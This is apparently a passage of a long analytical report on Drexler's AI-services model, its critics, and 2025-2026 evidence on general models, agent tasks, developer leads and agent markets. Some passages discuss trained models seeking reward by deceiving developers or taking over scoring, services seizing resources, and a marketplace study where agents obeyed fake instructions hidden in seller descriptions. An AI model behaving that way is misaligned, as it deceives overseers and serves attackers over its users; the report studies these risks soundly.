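The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen had already argued in 2016 that tools would lose out to agents. An AI that only gives advice has to wait for a person to act on it, while an agent can act at once. Gwern also argued that agents would be better at thinking, because an agent can make itself more intelligent by choosing which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which tools to use.

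Shah answered the second point on behalf of CAIS. A translation service may not be able to improve its own thinking, but other services can do that for it, so it benefits without becoming an agent. This reply works less well against the first point, because a person who has to approve every step still takes time, and a competitor can save that time by removing the person.

Drexler had considered such pressure. He expected people to hand over tactical decisions, where speed matters, but to keep strategic ones, where the stakes are higher and there is time to judge the AI's advice. People could keep these decisions and still benefit from the AI's ability, because an AI that can make an excellent decision can also suggest excellent options.

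The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the proposal with Drexler over several months but was not convinced. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) imagined a chief executive who relies on one AI for strategy and another to carry it out. If the executive can no longer improve on either AI's work, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The separate AIs then merge into one system, and its owners may give it an unbounded goal such as "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

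Shah thought the executive could stay. He compared the arrangement to using a map app: a driver nearly always follows the route but checks that it doesn't lead down a closed road. Ngo replied that the AI would then be equivalent to today's chief executive and the human to today's board. He described this as an AI acting on its own while a person stands ready to stop it.

Both descriptions could be accurate for the same company. The person's ability to tell a bad plan from a good one is what matters, and a driver can judge a route much better than a board can judge a strategy that no human could have devised.

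### Can the work be divided up?

Ngo's broader objection was that powerful services are each hard to make safe, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

He doubted that complex tasks split neatly. To write his comments, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, update it as he went, and draw on much else that he knew. He could not see how one service could understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that wrote the comments. He accepted that an advanced AI might have parts, but he expected training to shape them, in ways that people might not understand. If such parts counted as services, he wrote, one could also call each lobe of the human brain a service.

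People also use the same basic faculties for most of what they do. If a legal service and a medical service both need to read, reason and plan, building those abilities twice is wasteful. A single system that could learn new jobs as quickly as a person does would be more efficient, and Ngo thought it would no longer be a service in Drexler's sense. Yudkowsky had made a similar point against narrow AIs in 2008 with his toaster argument.

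Shah's doubts came from the recent history of AI. Researchers in computer vision and language processing had once built systems from separate hand-designed stages, but they found that one network trained on the whole task, from raw input to final output, usually did better. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* (2026) describes the best-known statement of this pattern, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. He argued that methods that make good use of more computing power keep beating those that rely on human expertise. Shah therefore expected integrated systems to replace services later, although services would come first because structured systems need less computing power.

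Drexler replied to Shah by email that integrated agents seem more flexible and efficient only because their mechanism is hidden. In the report, he had argued that specialised parts can learn things that a system trained on one job would miss. For instance, a car trained only on roads may rarely see a child chase a ball, but children often do this in playgrounds, so a separate model of human behaviour could help the car drive.

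The example supports using broad training data at least as much as it supports using separate components, because one large model trained on data about both roads and playgrounds would also learn about children and balls.

### Who would own the services?

Drexler's model allows for one company to own a comprehensive set of services, just as he and Miller had allowed for a market with a single owner in 1988. He expected the capacity for AI research to be widespread, so the model is easy to mistake for a prediction of global takeoff. But in one chapter of the report, he also argues that automated research is compatible with both strong and weak centralisation, and that faster progress could concentrate capabilities.

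Hanson (2019), in *How lumpy AI services?*, discussed market concentration a few weeks after the report appeared. He began with Marx and Engels, who expected a monopolist to take over each industry and the monopolists to merge into a few giant firms. Hanson compared this to the common expectation that wars will end with one empire ruling the world. Concentration is more likely if AI services are lumpy, meaning that progress comes in a few large pieces rather than many small ones, because whoever holds a large piece could dominate a market.

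Hanson expected AI to develop in small pieces. *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview by AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, reports that he thought AI was unlikely to be lumpy enough to arrive without much warning. He also thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks far too long. That mistake doesn't show that he was wrong about lumpiness, but progress has been faster than his picture of slow accumulation suggested.

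Drexler had no real answer to Hanson's question because his model doesn't depend on one. The model describes how the work is organised, and a monopolist can also organise its work as services.

### Drexler's revision after language models

A month after the report appeared, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2. Four years later, with GPT-4 available, Drexler reviewed the report chapter by chapter in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* (2023). He thought the abstract model fitted reality quite well, but admitted that the technology had diverged far from what he had anticipated.

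| Subject | Drexler in 2019 | Drexler in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of services | Different specialised systems provide different services | One general technology can provide many of them |
| Difficulty of general systems | Fitting every ability into one agent makes it much harder to build | Language models undercut this argument "significantly (but not decisively)" |
| General agents | They offer no compelling value over services | They may be easier to build than he had thought, and people will probably build them |
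| Knowledge of the world | An AI may need to learn by acting in human-like environments | Models can learn a great deal from text, with little or no acting |
| Dangerous behaviour | A system of services need not behave like a single agent | This still holds in principle, but a model that can imitate many kinds of people could also act out a dangerous agent |

Drexler tried to defend the central idea by separating what a system can do from what people use it for. Developers use extra training or instructions to adapt a general model into a service focused on a particular job. He stated the principle as "Generality facilitates specialization."

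In other essays that year, he described "open agencies", in which different models take on fairly stable roles, such as proposing plans and criticising them. This is more like an office with departments than his earlier picture, in which each task was sent to the nearest tile. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable or safer than such an agency. He expected the main threat to come from people who used AI irresponsibly or maliciously.

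The revision makes the theory more realistic but harder to test. A single general model that did most jobs would have been evidence against the 2019 version, but under the 2023 version Drexler could count that model as many services. Ngo had warned of this when he wrote that a fuzzy notion of "service" was replacing the fuzzy notion of AGI.

### General models and specialists since 2025

The original report makes some claims that events could prove wrong. Drexler wrote that it would be surprising if any single network architecture were best for all of choosing Go moves, recognising faces and translating English into French. He thought it implausible that training one system by reinforcement learning would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving. He also found it hard to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalise across the full range of human knowledge.

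By the end of 2026, that last idea is no longer hard to imagine. Each leading AI developer's main product is a general model that translates, writes software, answers medical questions, interprets images and does mathematics. Many of the remaining specialised systems also use the Transformer architecture.

General models can overtake specialized systems quickly, as they did in mathematics. In 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, two systems Google DeepMind built for mathematics, solved four of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems and came one point short of a gold medal. Experts first translated the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took days of computing. In July 2025, an experimental general-purpose model from OpenAI and a version of Gemini, Google DeepMind's general model, reached gold-medal scores. Gemini solved five problems in ordinary language and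 within the human time limit.

Ngo thought services might come first because deep learning would succeed wherever data was plentiful but would not learn to reason in general ways. A program might then replace most lawyers by imitating court documents, without understanding the law as people do. The Olympiad results are evidence against this view, since AI could reason in general ways well before it had taken over most professions.

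Drexler's principle from 2023 has held up better. Google prepared its model for the Olympiad with extra training in step-by-step reasoning and a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems. The general model came first and made the specialised version easy to produce. Specialised systems are also still used for tasks with unusual inputs or outputs, such as predicting the shapes of proteins or driving a car.

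The internal structure of general models partly fits Drexler's account. He had drawn attention to a 2017 translation system with thousands of small networks, called experts, and a component that selected a few of them for each fragment of text. The experts became specialised during training without anyone assigning them subjects. This design is now common. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each word or piece of a word. Dividing the work among experts saves a great deal of computing power, as Drexler expected.

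However, these experts aren't services, because they have no tasks that a customer could recognise, developers train them together, and nobody can take one out and sell it. They are much closer to Ngo's brain lobes than to Drexler's separately tested components.

Some commercial systems do combine whole models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it included a router that sent easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a model that reasoned for longer. The router was a simple version of Drexler's matching service, but it chose mainly by difficulty, and both models were generalists. A larger set of specialised agents, none of which is general alone, would be closer to what later writers call patchwork AGI.

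### How long can a bounded task last?

As Ngo summarised it, Drexler's model implied that there would be little demand for unified AIs that carry out large tasks on their own, because systems of services would do those tasks as well or better. Demand for such AIs has been strong, at least in programming. A programming agent gets a goal, reads the existing code, decides what to change, runs tests and corrects its own mistakes. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that its agent Claude Code had reached a billion dollars in annualised revenue about six months after its public release.

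The tasks have also become longer. In March 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measured tasks by how long they take skilled people. It found that the length of task AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months for six years. As of late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a person a day or more.

A long task can still be bounded. If a company asks an agent to fix a fault, gives it a day and a budget, and shuts it down afterwards, the agent fits Drexler's definition of a service. It may also use other services, such as a search engine or a second model that checks the code. Drexler always said that agents would be among the products.

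These agents do weaken his argument about incentives. He thought companies would have little reason to combine planning, knowledge and action in one general system, but customers are paying for such systems. As Ngo expected, this saves them from dividing up the work and fitting the pieces back together. The risk Ngo described would come with open-ended goals, such as running a company indefinitely. Sales of day-long programming jobs are only weak evidence of demand for that, but as tasks get longer, customers have fewer chances to check the work.

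Time limits also restrain a system less as its abilities grow. Shah accepted that a rational service would seize more resources if this helped it finish its task, but hoped that it would have no opportunity to do so in the time allowed. That hope is reasonable for a translation service that runs for a second, but less so for an agent that works for a day with internet access.

### Do trained models seek reward?

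Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts, and the score is called a reward. AI safety researchers had often treated systems trained this way as agents that want reward. If that were right, a powerful system might deceive its developers or take control of the scoring to get more reward.

Drexler argued that this confuses the training process with its product. Training uses rewards to adjust the agent, but the trained agent does its job without any reward. His example was a DeepMind project that trained agents to play several Atari games. The games are scored so differently that adding the points together would be meaningless, so the researchers had to keep rescaling them to make training work. The scores were signals for adjusting the agents, not a measure of anything the agents valued. In 2023 he wrote that language models fitted this account too.

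One possible test would be to teach a model that its grader and its users want different things, for example that the grader prefers short answers and the users prefer long ones. A model that simply does its task has no reason to side with the grader, while one that has learned to aim for high scores does. Researchers could repeat the test on versions of the model from different stages of training to see whether later versions side with the grader more often.

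Even if models did learn to seek reward, Drexler's description of how training works could still be right, because the reward would act on the model from outside and he had claimed only that reinforcement learning *need not* produce reward-seeking agents. But if pleasing the grader is a good strategy across many tasks, training could reinforce it like any other useful habit, and the model could keep doing it after the rewards stop.

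That possibility is a problem for Drexler's claim that optimisation keeps a service focused on its job. Optimisation focuses a system on whatever earns a high score, which is the intended job only if the score measures it well. A narrow translator has few ways to score well without translating well, but a general model trained on thousands of tasks could learn what graders tend to reward and apply that knowledge in each new service it provides.

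## How far ahead are the leading developers?

Yudkowsky expected one project to pull far ahead, while Hanson expected leads to stay small. Drexler's model works with one owner or many, so it doesn't settle the question. Since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, researchers have scored hundreds of models on common scales, which provides some evidence of how far ahead the leading developer gets and how long it stays there.

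### Who has been in front

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

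The race was less open than those 17 changes suggest, because in eight of them OpenAI replaced its own model, according to Epoch AI's dated list of record-setting models. Between 29 February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and 9 June 2026, OpenAI held first place on about 80% of the days, Anthropic on 15% and Google on 5%.

But OpenAI never built a large lead in all that time in front. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026, it scored 162.5 to 161.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, with a margin of error of about three points on each score. Another version of the index from Epoch AI has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, 161.3 to 161.0. Individual models also fall quickly in the ranking. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked second of 148 models at its release in November 2025 and has since fallen to 61st of 240, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*.

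### Different tests, different leaders

Late 2026 results make it even harder to name one leader. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, using a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, confirmed the result. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

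The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. In figures that Anthropic published in November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about 21%. This two-to-one lead may amount to only a couple of months of progress, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, from September, scored about 21% as well. OpenAI also released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, that month.

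Companies further back can be ahead on particular tests too. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published results on 35 benchmarks when it announced Kimi K3. The model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Moonshot chose which benchmarks to publish, so these counts probably overstate how well Kimi K3 compares. In a late-2026 ranking of office work in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash has 1,746 points and Claude Fable 5.2, at one of its higher effort settings, has 1,753. The 7-point gap is smaller than the margins of error, which are more than 20 points.

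### Measuring the lag

The best-measured gap is between closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as well. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models.

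Kimi K3.1 Pro had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. A lag measured this way grows by one day every day until the next open release reduces it, so the result depends partly on the date of measurement. The method also slightly understates the lag, because the closed model used for comparison may have scored well above the open one.

Epoch AI dealt with the timing problem by calculating the lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and averaging the results, which gave four months. To allow for noisy scores, it counted an open-weight model as having caught up if that model came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the data. When it required a strictly higher score instead, the average rose to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at the pace of 14 points a year that Epoch AI found for the frontier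 since late 2024.

There are separate estimates for hacking ability because governments worry about it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 comparison by Britain's AI Security Institute, put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated attack against a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

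| Period or date | Estimate by | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI | Many benchmarks | 3.5 months on average |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Many benchmarks | 4 months on average, or 6 on the stricter count |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 months, or 6 for the best American model |

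These figures show no clear trend. The confidence interval on Epoch's first estimate ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months, so the rise to four months could easily be chance. A single release can also change the gap a lot. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb calculated that the gap peaked at almost ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and had narrowed to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. But *How far behind are open models?*, which used a different set of 17 benchmarks, found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, its first major reasoning model.

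The same analysis found that followers lag by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers of open-weight models may tune them more heavily for the public tests. If so, the private benchmarks give a more accurate estimate of the lag.

### Why rivals catch up

Of the things on Hanson's list that shrink a lead, leaks and shared inputs are both easy to find in this industry.

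Developers still share a good deal by publishing. Anyone can study or adapt an open-weight model, and its developers usually describe its architecture, though they share less about their data. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) checked 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data. Even so, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

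Staff who change companies take unpublished knowledge with them. People who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in early 2025. In July 2026 the company released Inkling-Small, a model that scores 150.2 on Epoch AI's index, level with GPT-5, which was released eleven months earlier. Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in the summer of 2025. Its best new model was about 12 points behind the leader on the same index in April 2025 and 6 points behind a year later. Meta was also spending heavily on computing, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new staff alone.

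Rivals can also train on a leader's outputs, the distillation described earlier. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It is hard to know how much this helped them, and one case suggests that followers don't always need distillation. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first AI that could build sophisticated hacking tools from start to finish on its own, and gave access only to trusted defenders of computer systems. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that about five months later GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. GLM-5.3's developer can't have had much access to Mythos Preview, though it could have learned from other models with similar skills.

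Hardware suppliers have a strong incentive to sell to several competitors. Nvidia's chips are in most developers' data centres. Google designs its own AI chips and earns money by renting them to other companies. In October 2025 Anthropic, one of Google's two closest rivals, agreed to use up to a million of these chips, which helps it keep up with Google.

### What keeps the leaders ahead

Training a leading model costs far more than a small group could pay. DeepSeek said the final training run for V3, its December 2024 model, cost about $5.6 million. xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, used roughly 150 times as much computation, by Epoch AI's estimates. At the same price per operation, its training would have cost more than $800 million. Neither figure includes salaries or failed experiments.

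But training with more computing power has not reliably put a developer ahead. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about an eighth of Grok 4's computing power, and GPT-5 scored higher when it came out a month later. In December 2025, less than five months after Grok 4's release, DeepSeek's V3.2 came within half a point of Grok 4's score with less than a hundredth of the computing power. The computing figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, but the differences would still be big even if the figures were far off. Mertens and colleagues found that computing power explained most of the performance at the frontier, but it seems to matter less for a developer that only has to repeat what others have done.

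Access to new chips may matter more than the total amount of computing. The investor Tunguz attributes a jump in the capabilities of the best closed models in 2026 partly to the first use of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training, but also to better architectures, and doesn't separate the two effects. US export controls have restricted Chinese developers' access to the most advanced chips since 2022, which gives American companies an advantage that published research can't remove.

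Revenue pays for the next round of training. By the writer Benjamin Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert treats the long-term race as more about economics than ability. He also thinks closed developers could pull ahead by training models directly on feedback from their users, which a company with few users can't do.

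Cheaper competitors put some of this revenue at risk. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on tasks that both models solved every time. A customer with a task that both can do has little reason to pay more than twice as much for Claude. The leaders keep their revenue mostly by making models that can do new kinds of work, which leaves open models in what Interconnects calls "perpetual catch-up".

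### Models the public can't use

All of these lags are measured from when a closed model becomes public. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI thinks its estimate is too low because leading developers sometimes hold back their best models for commercial or safety reasons.

OpenAI's o3 shows how much the choice of starting date can change the measured lead. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. The first open-weight model to pass o3's score on Epoch AI's index was Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in January 2026, nine months after o3's release and thirteen months after its announcement. The comparison is not exact, because the version OpenAI released differed from the one it had announced. OpenAI must also have had a working model some time before the announcement.

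Followers hold models back too. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 before it released the weights, so the true gap between the two laboratories may not be much larger than the public one. At the frontier, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview but soon had competition. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month, and AISI ranked both models among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen.

The leading developer's true lead is probably still longer than the public figures suggest, and it would grow if companies began keeping their best models for their own use. Outsiders might not notice for some time, because the public rankings could still show the developers close together.

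### What a few months are worth

The earlier formula, in which a leader with a lag of L is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/T) when capability doubles every T months, needs something that can double. Mozilla used METR's task lengths, and estimated that they double every 5.5 months for closed models and that open models are 4.4 months behind. The leader's advantage is then

2^(4.4/5.5) = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74.

When the best closed model can manage a twelve-hour task, the best open model can manage one of about seven hours. This gap matters to customers, but it is far from a decisive strategic advantage.

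Faster progress would change this if the lags stayed the same:

| Lag | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 days (best open-weight model in December 2026) | 1.5 times | 2.9 times | 8 times |
| 4.4 months (task length) | 1.7 times | 4.6 times | 21 times |
| 6.5 months (hacking) | 2.3 times | 9.5 times | 91 times |
| 9 months (private benchmarks) | 3.1 times | 23 times | 512 times |

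The columns are only rough estimates because they apply METR's doubling time to lags from other tests. If capability doubled every month, a follower that is now 4.4 months behind would have to cut its lag to about 24 days to keep the leader's advantage from rising above 1.74.

Some evidence suggests that followers speed up along with the leader. Epoch AI found that progress on its index became 90% faster in April 2024. It put the average gap at 7 points up to October 2025, and the gap was 8 points in early 2026. If the followers had kept to their old pace, the gap would have widened steadily after April 2024. Open models had taken about 14 months to match GPT-4, much longer than the typical lag since.

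Mozilla found that the length of tasks that open models could complete was doubling every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That seems unlikely, since followers often slow down once they have copied what the leader has already shown them. The 2024 speed-up is also a mild test of whether followers can keep up, because part of it came from reasoning models, which DeepSeek copied within months. A secret method that made progress ten times faster would be a much harder test.

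### A few companies, close together

So far, Hanson has been right that leads would stay small. OpenAI held first place for most of a period of more than two years, but it never got so far ahead that rivals couldn't catch up, even though it could reinvest its revenue and use its own unpublished methods. This record fits poorly with Yudkowsky's view that improvements would stay with whoever made them.

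But Hanson had imagined a large community of developers, and only a few are at the frontier. Only three companies have held first place since 2023. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier up to early 2026 came from the United States, with Chinese models seven months behind on average and never less than four. New capabilities start in very few places and then spread to many others. The number of leading projects looks like the local extreme in Yudkowsky's comparison of scenarios, but the size of their leads looks like the global one.

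Today's small leads don't rule out Yudkowsky's scenario, in which the decisive gap opens late. Bostrom compares the lag between developers with the length of the takeoff. By that comparison, a takeoff lasting several years would give even open-weight developers time to go through it too. A two-month takeoff would probably leave them out, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might all take part. If the takeoff lasted only a few days, even the second-placed company could be too late, since a model typically leads for about seven weeks before another passes it.

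## Do agents form an economy? The patchwork AGI hypothesis and the first agent markets

General ability could first appear in a network of AI agents, none of which has it alone. Rankings of AI developers would miss this because they compare individual models. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call this possibility "patchwork AGI" in *Distributional AGI Safety*, where they define AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do. They argue that most safety research assumes AGI will arrive as a single system from a single developer.

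In their account, agents have different strengths because they run on different models, use different tools or follow different built-in procedures. An agent that can't do a job passes it to one that can, or splits it into pieces for others. The network can then get around the limits of each agent, such as how much text it can handle at once. In the same way, a research institute takes on projects that no one on its staff could finish alone.

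Their main example is a financial report on a company. Agent A coordinates the job. Agent B searches for market news and the company's official filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income. Agent D, which can run code, analyses the trends. Agent A then writes up the results. Together the four can produce a report that none could produce alone.

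The example has dated quickly. The paper puts the limit for most models at software tasks of under three hours, but agents now often finish day-long tasks. A leading agent in late 2026 can also search, read filings and run code by itself. Splitting the report among several agents might still save time or money, but a patchwork AGI needs jobs that no single agent can do, and the number of those jobs shrinks every few months.

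Tomašev and colleagues credit Drexler's model of AI services as a precedent. Drexler mostly pictured bounded services, whereas they describe agents that choose whom to work with, buy skills from each other and form groups that act like firms. They also worry more than he did about a general system that nobody set out to build. Skills might accumulate slowly across a network, or a better program for assigning tasks might suddenly make the whole network more capable, and in either case people might not notice at first.

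Some members of the network could be human. If the agents set the goals and hire people only for narrow jobs, such as manual work, the researchers would still count the network as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. In 1988, Miller and Drexler also expected programs to hire people.

### Why not use one model for everything?

The economic case for a patchwork is that the best general models cost too much for most jobs, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. This demand supports many specialised agents. Tomašev and colleagues think specialists could survive even if the best models became much cheaper, because a specialist might still cost slightly less.

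However, a slight discount may not be enough. Hiring a specialist saves money only if

specialist's price + cost of finding, briefing and checking it < general model's price.

As models get cheaper, coordination makes up more of the total cost of using a specialist. Suppose a general model charges $1.00 for a job, while a specialist charges 20 cents and coordination adds 30 cents. Using the specialist saves 50 cents. If the general model's price later falls to 40 cents and the specialist's to 10 cents, but coordination still costs 30 cents, the two options cost the same.

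The researchers expect the network of agents to stay sparse if deploying them remains expensive, but adoption could rise very fast if common standards make deployment nearly free. They also compare AI with electricity, which raised firms' productivity only after firms reorganised around it, so a slow start would not refute their hypothesis.

But price pressure doesn't necessarily favour specialists. In the British AI Security Institute's price comparison, the cheaper rival to Claude was GLM-5.2, another general model.

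### A society inside one model

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect intelligence to grow the way a city does, through billions of people working with hundreds of billions of agents. They call the idea of a single mind improving itself to godlike ability "almost certainly wrong".

They argue partly from history. Primate intelligence rose with the size of the social group. Language let people build on knowledge without rediscovering it, and writing and law let institutions do things that no member fully understood. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without knowing what they did for the wider economy. But Yudkowsky's chimpanzee example is a problem for this argument, because chimpanzees live in groups too, and human societies also needed a change in the individual brain.

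Their more direct evidence comes from inside single models. In a study by Evans, Agüera y Arcas and other researchers, the reasoning of two models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, resembled a conversation between people with different points of view who question and check each other. Nobody had trained the models to do this, but training that rewarded only correct answers made it more common. The researchers also deliberately prompted and amplified these conversations, and concluded that the conversations caused the models' better results on hard problems.

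This is reasonable support for the view that good reasoning resembles a debate. But it fits poorly with the patchwork hypothesis, because the whole debate happens inside one model with one owner. If a model can criticize its own reasoning, its user has less reason to hire other agents to do it. An intelligence explosion could be social in Evans and colleagues' sense and still take place within one company.

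### How agents connect

A network of agents needs common standards for communication. Anthropic published the best-known one, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. It gives AI applications a standard way to use outside tools and data. Connecting ten applications to a hundred tools could otherwise take 1,000 connectors, one for each pair. With MCP, each application and each tool needs only one, for a total of 110. An application can also request a list of available tools, so an agent can use tools its developers never planned for.

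Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), from April 2025, lets agents send each other tasks. An agent publishes a description of what it can do, reports its progress on the tasks it receives, and returns the results. It doesn't have to reveal how it works. In Miller and Drexler's agoric systems, programs likewise could not read each other's contents without consent.

MCP spread quickly. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers and 97 million monthly downloads of the software kits when it gave MCP to the Linux Foundation in December 2025. But MCP mostly connects models to tools such as calendars and databases, so these figures are little evidence that agents work with each other. A2A launched with more than 50 partner companies, which shows that companies were interested in it but not how much they use it.

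Many entries in public agent directories are incomplete or unresponsive, judging by ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*. The tracker had read about 1.7 million registrations of agents under one blockchain standard, and only 12% included a readable description. It tried to contact 2,040 hosts and got answers from 270. These counts come from one site, use its own definitions, and leave out agents that companies connect privately.

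### Two experimental markets

Agents that can find each other still have to make sensible deals. For *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues built a simulated market at Microsoft in which AI agents bought for customers and sold for businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant with empanadas and free parking. It would search, question restaurants' agents, receive offers and pay. At the start it had no information about prices or parking, and the restaurants' agents had none about the customer's budget.

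The researchers scored each purchase as

customer's gain = V × F − P,

where V is the value of a satisfied customer's order, F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and P is the price. They set V at twice the average price. If a meal costs $20 on average and the agent finds it for $18 at a restaurant with parking, the customer gains $22. If the restaurant has no parking, the customer loses $18.

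When the search tool gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Agents did worse when they had to write their own searches, but the leading models still beat a simple rule that chose the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and didn't check for parking.

The agents did worse when they had more choice. When the researchers raised the number of search results from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. They also tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave fast sellers a 10- to 30-fold advantage in most tests. Several models, including GPT-4o, could be tricked into paying a business that hid fake instructions in its description, though Claude Sonnet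 4.5 resisted nearly every such attempt.

The preference for first offers weakens the case that a market of agents would be intelligent. Prices in a market carry information because buyers compare them. If buyers take the first acceptable offer, a business gains more by answering quickly than by improving its food. But the simulation used 2025 models and didn't let them learn from earlier purchases. Newer agents with access to sellers' reputations might shop much better.

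Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents traded real goods for the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got an agent with a $100 budget. These agents then bargained in the company's chat system, with no human approving any deal, and one bought an employee a snowboard he already owned. The agents made 186 trades worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to hand over the goods.

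Anthropic also ran three simulated versions of the market, for a total of four. In two of the four, each participant had an even chance of getting a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. On average, Opus got $3.64 more for the same item, in a market where the median price was $12. People with Opus agents also made about two more deals each.

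The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where the midpoint, 4, meant fair, participants rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference to its results, so the choice of model mattered more than the instructions.

The participants were volunteers from one company, and the sums were small. Still, the results suggest that if better agents routinely get better terms when trading with weaker agents, trade could widen a leading developer's advantage as well as spread its benefits.

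Neither experiment tested the kind of trade a patchwork AGI depends on, in which an agent that lacks a skill buys it from another agent. The Microsoft agents ordered meals and hired contractors, and the Anthropic agents swapped their owners' belongings.

### Two million agents, few conversations

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and soon had more than two million registered agents, according to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026). For *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 40 days of activity up to 9 March and found that only about 120,000 agents had posted anything.

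Those agents wrote 1.3 million posts, and the site received 6.7 million comments, but there was little conversation. More than 91% of the agents that posted never returned to their own threads. Only 3.3% of interactions went both ways, compared with 22% to 60% on human networks. Nearly 98% of agents never posted in a community that matched their own profile.

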